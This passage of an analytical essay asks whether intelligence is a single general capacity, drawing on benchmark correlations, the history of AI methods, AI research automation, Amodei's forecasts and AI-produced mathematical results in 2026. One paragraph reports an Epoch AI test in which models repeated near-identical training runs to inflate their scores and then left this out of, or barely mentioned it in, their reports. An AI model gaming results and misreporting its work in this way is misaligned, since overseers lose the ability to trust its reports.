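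Psychologists designed the catalogue to describe differences between people, so it can easily leave out skills that every adult has but a machine might lack, such as recognising a kitchen from a new angle or knowing when a client is annoyed.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from the discussion and measure generality directly, as a system's expected performance over the whole range of tasks that people want done. They point out that this doesn't require believing in an underlying capacity. They add that the average isn't enough, since one system might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails some easy ones and passes some hard ones. Only the first is predictable, and they count it as more general because its successes are concentrated on the easier tasks.

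This captures the awkward fact that a jagged system can succeed on a hard task and fail on an easier one. But the formula makes sense only for comparing systems with similar averages. A program that could do only the very easiest tasks would have its successes packed tightly together, so it would come out as more general than one that could do those tasks and many harder ones. The formula also assumes an agreed order of difficulty, but tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines.

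Dhar and colleagues also object that scores on the earlier ARC-AGI tests didn't match the rankings on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. I put less weight on this objection, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

### Shared mechanism or shared training

Benchmark scores could have one dominant dimension for two different reasons, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and the "contingent" explanations. The deep explanation is that one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The contingent explanation is that each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores rise together.

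One version of the contingent explanation is based on shared training data. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. If each benchmark draws on many small pieces of that text, and larger models absorb more of them, scores on different benchmarks will correlate in the way Thomson described, even if the models have no general ability.

Epoch AI regards Claude's profile of abilities as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became the best at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI finds it stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on industry-specific training data, which they would have less reason to do if skill in one domain carried over freely to others. The spending isn't conclusive, because training on a few industries might help with many others.

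One test would be to write a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data and see whether the scores follow *G*. If they did, shared data would be a poor explanation for *G*. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contains. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a benchmark, and the rise in scores from under 1% to 81.2% in nine months is hard to attribute to memorised text. But some of its games are public, and developers had a strong incentive to train models on similar ones.

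Experiments on training would tell us more. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in programming, then test both on programming, chemistry and contract law. The extra training should raise all three scores if the deep explanation is right, but only the programming score if the contingent one is. Researchers could also train models of the same design on collections of text that don't overlap. If the models' scores still showed a strong general factor, shared data couldn't be the cause.

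A third experiment, based on Chollet's distinction, would remove a whole subject from the training text of several models, then teach it to all of them with the same small set of examples. If the models with the highest *G* learned the new subject fastest, *G* would measure something like an ability to learn. If they all learned at the same rate, it would mostly measure how much each had already covered in training. Existing scores can't replace these experiments, because nearly every model in the tables comes from a developer that was trying to raise all the scores at once.

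## Whether AI advances through general methods or domain by domain

Over seventy years of AI research, some researchers have looked for one method that would work everywhere, while others have given each program expert knowledge of a single domain. Those looking for a general method did badly at first, but they should have done better in the long run if intelligence is one capacity.

### The General Problem Solver

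In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation, wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS). It was the first program to separate knowledge of a problem from the method of solving it. A user described a problem's objects, allowed moves and goal, and GPS applied the same method to any problem described this way.

The method, means-ends analysis, has three steps:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
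2. Find a move that would remove that difference.
3. Make the move if the rules allow it. If something is in the way, make clearing it a new goal and go back to step 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, with three discs stacked on the left one and the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the right peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPS treats the large disc's position as the most important difference from the goal. It can't move that disc while the other two are on top, so it sets a subgoal of moving them to the middle peg. The small disc is also blocking the medium one, so GPS moves the small disc to the right peg first. It can then move the medium disc to the middle, the small disc on top of it, and the large disc to the right peg. The same reasoning brings the other two across in three more moves, for a total of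 seven, the fewest possible.

The puzzle suits this method because the user has specified which differences matter most, and each obstacle has an obvious remedy. In most real problems, several moves look equally promising at every step. A problem that takes 20 steps, with six plausible moves at each, has 6²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.7 million billion. A computer checking a million of them every second would need 116 years to check them all. GPS could solve puzzles and prove simple theorems, but it failed on practical problems because they had too many possible sequences to search.

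In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell wrote that the problems machines could handle would soon be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). But by the end of the 1960s, most researchers had given up on solving everything at once and were working on specific problems.

### Expert systems

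Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, thought GPS lacked knowledge. Suppose that in the example above, a specialist's knowledge rules out four of the six moves at every step. That leaves 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which the same computer can check in a second. No plausible improvement in the general search method would have saved as much time.

From 1965 Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements by using chemists' rules to discard impossible candidates. Another Stanford program, MYCIN, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists found 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford doctors in the comparison. MYCIN's builders later removed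 the medical rules and used the simple reasoning engine that remained with rules about other subjects. The engine was general, but it couldn't solve problems in any subject until someone supplied the rules for it.

Supplying expert systems with knowledge took a lot of work. Engineers had to interview experts, who often couldn't explain how they reached their decisions, and Feigenbaum himself called this the bottleneck of the approach. Digital Equipment Corporation saved millions of dollars a year with an expert system that configured customers' computers, but its staff had to keep rewriting thousands of rules as the products changed.

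Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside the cases their builders had foreseen. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a skin-disease program that was given a description of a rusty car and diagnosed measles. Lenat thought such programs needed common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, Cyc still couldn't reason about everyday life as flexibly as he had hoped.

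### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that simpler methods overtake these programs by using more computing power as it becomes much cheaper. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep improving with more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained linguists' knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

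Chess illustrates both stages. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, and it judged them using thousands of features that its engineers had built in with help from grandmasters. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and random play. It played tens of millions of games against itself, while a neural network learned to predict who would win and which moves its search would prefer. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After four hours on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

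AlphaZero's network did the job of Feigenbaum's experts by ruling out most moves so that the search could concentrate on the rest. This is the best single piece of evidence that a general method can replace knowledge people used to supply domain by domain.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence for the unity claim. Although DeepMind used the same method for each game, it trained a new network from scratch each time. The chess network couldn't play Go, and nothing it had learned made Go any quicker to learn. Games also have exact rules, so AlphaZero could practise millions of times in simulation, which nobody can do with clinical trials or diplomacy.

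The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks, such as image-recognition networks built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Roitblat goes further, arguing that people do nearly all the real problem-solving because they choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, while the machine only adjusts numbers. His list of what people contribute is useful, but AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, which counts against his conclusion that such models couldn't solve a problem needing a new insight unless someone had already published the answer.

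### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, what would make an AI very capable. Yudkowsky thought it would mostly be architecture, the basic design of a mind. He pointed out that human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have developed space programmes. He argued that if a modest change in design can make that much difference, one team might find a design that was good at nearly everything, and the resulting system could then redesign itself within weeks or even days.

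Hanson thought AI would advance mostly through content, meaning a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, few of which matter much alone. He admired Cyc for this reason. He expected AI to improve as economies do, with many teams making small advances and copying or buying one another's, so that no team would get far ahead of the rest. He attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to our ability to share what we learn.

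Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go without any human games. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, since a fairly simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that success at one game with simple rules was little evidence about systems with a wide range of abilities.

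Large language models support Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. One fairly simple design, the transformer, learned law, chemistry and programming from a single training procedure, without anyone entering facts by hand. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc. But the models needed an enormous amount of content, most of which people had already written, and several companies have stayed close together in the lead, as Hanson would have expected. The range of skills one network can hold gives some support to the unity claim, but the way it acquired them does not, since it was trained on text about all of these subjects.

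### Training on one failure at a time

Developers now add to this general training with a great deal of work on particular skills. They build training environments that set a task and check the result automatically. For example, an environment might contain a faulty program and tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely.

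Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sees this as evidence that models become good at what they practise. He cites the company Mechanize, which describes an engineer spending about a week on each environment to correct one failure noticed in a leading model. This work and developers' spending on industry-specific data both suggest that skill doesn't carry over freely between domains.

Reed argues against a popular forecast in which companies first automate AI research, and the automated researchers then quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems already do a major part of that research. Reed accepts that AI research may soon be automated but doubts that the other skills will follow, for two main reasons.

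The first is a lack of data. For programming, the internet contains the work itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company from such text would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Reed thinks a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because it would still have no relevant examples to learn from.

His other reason is that researchers shut inside a data centre couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. He notes that software maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A system that trained only against its own tests might raise its scores for years without getting better at anything outside the laboratory.

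The second reason is stronger. The data argument goes too far, since it would also imply that no one could have designed the first aeroplane, when there were no successful ones to learn from. People can do a new job with little practice because some of what they learned elsewhere still applies, and the dispute is over how far this is true of AI models. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks. He wrote in May 2026, before leading models' scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply.

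An engineer who builds a training environment supplies a problem and a way of checking answers, but doesn't have to know how to solve the problem. This makes training environments more like the rules of chess that DeepMind gave AlphaZero than like expert systems. As with expert systems, though, somebody has to do more work for every new domain, at least until models can build good environments for themselves.

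### Can AI do AI research alone?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

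On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by chance, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models, which had probably read about the human method during training, did better but still fell short, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it.

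One method is a small sample, but other researchers found something similar. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

AI already speeds up human researchers a good deal, though. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from growing. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic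 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI researchers better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027.

These findings are compatible, since a tool can double a team's speed and still be unable to do its job. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrates the difference. An AI system made a piece of code used in AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. People, by contrast, invented Muon, a new method of adjusting a network during training that cut one small language model's training time by 21%.

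Even full automation of AI research wouldn't show that intelligence is one capacity, because AI research is itself a domain, and the one developers have most reason to train for. If intelligence is one capacity, a system that became excellent at AI research would also improve at work its developers hadn't targeted.

### Does skill in mathematics and code carry over?

In 2025, Maggie Huan, Xiang Yue and their colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. They trained copies of one fairly small model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The copies trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, also improved in other domains. Those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. The team also tested about 20 existing models that other developers had tuned for reasoning, and in most of them the gains in mathematics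 had not carried over.

This is evidence against Reed's suspicion that reinforcement learning improves only what a model practises. But the other domains included programming and science questions, which are fairly close to mathematics, and the training may have brought out abilities the model had already learned from text. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on today's largest models.

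The evidence on leading models comes from tracking which skills improve. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

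METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR had too few such tasks to estimate a rate of improvement.

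Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that critics mistake AI being worse at some tasks for AI improving slowly at them. He finds rapid progress nearly everywhere he looks, including on a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He thinks the skills that are hard to check are only a couple of years behind, although research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the rest.

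He may well be right about the pace, but his two explanations for it have opposite implications for the unity claim. The first is that models apply what they learn on checkable tasks to other tasks. The second is that the usual training methods also work on tasks that are harder to check, but take longer. If the second explanation accounts for most of the progress, developers are still improving models one domain at a time, though in more domains than the critics had noticed.

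Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* suggests that much of AI's progress is specific to particular domains. It found a recent speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models had to solve these without outside tools, which recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, so it could have missed a change.

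The other finding comes from inside OpenAI, whose agents now complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). The second kind of task may just be harder. Still, a company would expect someone hired for the first kind to be of some use with the second.

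AI models also show weaknesses in real work that benchmarks miss. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with AI companies' own records of how long a task their models can complete 80% of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

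### Which side the history favours

The approaches differ most clearly in what people have to supply before a system can work in a new domain.

| Approach | What people supply for each new domain | Where the skill comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | The objects, the moves and the differences that matter | Search |
| Expert systems | Hundreds or thousands of rules | The experts |
| Deep Blue | Detailed knowledge of chess | Search and the experts |
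| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Practice against itself |
| Language models trained on text | Nothing extra, if people have already written enough about it | Predicting text |
| Language models trained in environments | Tasks and a way to check the results | Practice, added to what the text taught |

The history of AI methods supports Sutton's view. Programs that learn have replaced handwritten rules in one domain after another. The no-free-lunch theorem did not prevent this, because the real world has patterns that one method can find in many places. GPS failed because it could search but not learn, so its failure is little evidence against general methods that do both.

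The history favours Feigenbaum and Hanson on the importance of content. Every successful system has needed a great deal of knowledge about its domain, and general methods have changed only where that knowledge comes from. A language model gets it from text and practice instead of interviews with experts, and is weakest where both text and practice are scarce. The record therefore best fits a modest version of the unity claim, that a single method of learning works in a very wide range of domains if it has enough material in each.

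The stronger claim, that a system which has mastered some domains can do well in the rest with little further training, remains unsettled. The experiment by Huan and her colleagues and the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 support it, while the weekly work of building training environments counts against it. If models carry over what they learn, the hundredth domain should need far less training than the tenth. The companies could say more than anyone else about whether it does, because they know how much training each new skill takes.

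## The case that more intelligence makes every problem easier

If the hundredth domain does turn out to need far less training than the tenth, the builders of a general problem solver would do most of the training once and could then use the system on everything else. The British mathematician I. J. Good made a version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Hassabis made a similar assumption when he proposed to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards. Altman has said that advanced AI may even solve physics.

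### What the argument assumes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a general solver takes 1,000 units of effort. If solving a problem takes 10 units without the solver and 2 with it, each use saves 8, and the savings match the effort of building it after 125 problems. If each use took 9 units, that would take 1,000 problems, and at 10 units there would be no savings. The effort for each use includes everything a problem needs besides thinking, such as running experiments, obtaining materials and getting other people's agreement.

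The full argument has five premises:

1. One system can work well in most of the domains people care about.
2. Applying it to a new problem costs much less than starting from scratch.
3. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back most solutions.
4. Further gains in intelligence keep helping, so the tenth helps about as much as the first.
5. The system does what people want. Good included this condition himself, since he required the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

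The first premise is the unity claim, although a wide enough bundle of specialised programs would support the argument equally well. Deutsch holds that only a lack of knowledge stops people from doing what physics allows. His view is close to the third premise, but people often need experiments as well as cleverness to gain knowledge.

Mathematics provides some evidence for the first two. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, a scorer ranks them and the model builds on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems from several areas. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months.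 The team saved time by not needing a different expert for each problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. But all of these problems belong to one subject, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same system could take on malaria with little extra effort.

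### Amodei's framework

Amodei makes the most careful version of the case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and can think at 10 to 100 times human speed. Its owners can run millions of copies, which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He kept this definition in his later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

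Amodei treats intelligence as a general ability to solve problems in many domains. In a footnote, he defers the debate over whether it is really one thing, but his argument requires only that it apply across many domains.

Amodei rejects two extreme forecasts about advanced AI. One is that it would solve everything within days, which he thinks impossible because somebody still has to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He takes a position between the two, based on the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with plenty of pilots can run short of planes, and a world with plenty of intelligence will similarly run short of something else. Amodei suggests five things that it might be.

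| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | No general way, though better instruments help in biology |
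| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or the science, so that trials become cheaper or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | None |

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.

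Amodei's central claim is that these factors severely limit intelligence at first, but that over the years it "routes around" most of them, even if they never disappear. He sets a deadline, which makes the claim possible to refute. Without one, its defenders could answer every disappointment by asking for a few more years.

He also disagrees with Good. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than many people imagine, because other factors increasingly limit progress as intelligence grows. Some readers found this too cautious, since he gives no separate reason why AI should stay only somewhat ahead of the best humans during those years. But on his account, an even smarter system would still have to wait for the mice to grow. He therefore accepts the fourth premise only in part.

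### Why biology should benefit most

Amodei, who used to work as a biologist, thinks that a very small number of discoveries drive progress in biology. He guesses that there is about one major discovery a year and that these account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as advanced microscopes, genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He has three reasons for believing that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

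The first argument is that very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. This is reasonable, though a scientist with one famous result also attracts money and gifted students, which make a second more likely.

Amodei also points out that scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. The example is weaker than it looks because much of the delay came from a shortage of data, which is one of his own limiting factors. In the 1980s, biologists had found a puzzling set of repeated DNA sequences, but they had few virus sequences to compare them with. Around 2005, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an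 immune system, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. Researchers then needed only about five years to turn that immune system into a gene editor.

His last reason is that successful projects often began as cheap sidelines rather than large, well-funded programmes, so ingenuity must matter more than money. We hear much less about the cheap sidelines that failed, and each success may have required many of them. Even so, the successes count against the idea that biology advances only as fast as its budgets allow.

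Amodei bases his best-known forecast on the tenfold increase. He predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He expects this to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and each needs several rounds of experiments. But many discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

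Running more projects in parallel produces more discoveries per year but doesn't speed up any one of them, and ten times as many projects would need about ten times the laboratory space unless AI also made experiments more efficient. Amodei expects better experimental design to make them somewhat more efficient. He thinks drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that better drugs would therefore pass faster.

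### Where Amodei is less sure, and Cowen's reply

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economies are complex, poverty and corruption worsen each other, and governments may not want a machine's advice. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He is encouraged by the East Asian countries that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, after their planners made a few good decisions.

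He makes no such prediction about peace and government. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, so he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. If two rival armies get equally better planners, neither is closer to winning, and the war need not end any sooner. The most careful defender of the tractability claim therefore doesn't believe that intelligence makes every problem easier.

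In a brief reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thought human imperfections, institutions and laws hold it back more than Amodei allows. Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he calls Cowen a careful thinker who has raised the worry that better-than-human intelligence might add little, but doubts that Cowen fully believes it.

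Amodei and Cowen disagree about degree. Cowen's short post gives no evidence, but Amodei offers some that supports Cowen's view. He lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. Amodei argues that medicine is different because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists. If both are right, AI could transform medicine within a decade and leave housing or energy largely unchanged.

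### What AI solved in 2026

Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. AI systems were doing that within two years of his essay.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a set on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs by making two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow substantially faster.

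By July, a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that move every point in space to a new position given by polynomials in the point's original coordinates. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial rule can always move the points back. Refuting it requires a rule that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

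In September OpenAI's model settled a much more famous question by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

The October result bears most directly on what intelligence can do, because it removed a supposed limit. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and every extra switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis,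 which holds that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case for *n* switches. Under this hypothesis, a cleverer method might take fewer steps, but the number would still grow exponentially with *n*.

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes roughly this many steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains:

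$$2^{\,O\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The *O* stands for multiplication by some constant. As *n* grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* can hold. Anthropic released its own refutation. Its *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

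This is the best support for the tractability claim from the mathematics of 2026. Computer scientists had relied for decades on a barrier that turned out not to exist, and other supposed barriers may not exist either. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

But nobody can solve a practical 3-SAT problem any faster than before. The fraction shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 switches and still 1/2 when the number of switches has 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the switches and rules number at least 2^131071, far more than any computer could store. Because the algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, the result doesn't make 3-SAT tractable in the computer scientist's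 sense either.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula for counting primes overestimates the 78,498 below a million by about 130. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. It is equivalent to a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Anthropic reported that in August a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of these zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

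Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that solved the problem. He had found it with Claude, and it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Claude did not solve the problem on its own, since Alpöge spent months giving it expert guidance.

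*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, and the model got the right final answer to 49. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model's answers cost less than $3 each on average.

### Exact statements and cheap checking

In all these cases, people could state the problem exactly in advance, and checking an answer took far less work than finding one. The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme example. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept it. One of these programs checked the entire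 proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The physics calculations were harder to check because there was no equivalent of Lean. Chandra and colleagues compared the model's answers with human solutions and at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

An unreliable solver can still be useful if its answers are cheap to check. Suppose a system gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts. Finding the right answer would take about a thousand checks, which would cost about $10 at a penny each but $1 billion at a million dollars each. The same system could therefore seem brilliant in one field and be useless in another, depending on the cost of checking.

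Mathematics also avoids most of Amodei's limiting factors, since a proof needs no laboratory animals or government permission. The results of 2026 therefore show how high the returns to intelligence can be when nothing else is scarce. They can't settle his disagreement with Cowen, which is about all the other domains. But they suggest reading Amodei's forecast for biology as, in effect, a bet that intelligence can make biology more like mathematics, because most of the discoveries on his list are instruments and techniques that let biologists test ideas more easily.

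### The Fields medallists' objection

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected in September to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Earlier in the year, more than 150 mathematicians had warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's abilities, Futurism reported.

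When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now deliver a solution without new ideas or the years of work that made them teachable. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will ruin good problems before anybody learns from them, and that students will lose the work that develops their skills. Within a week the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

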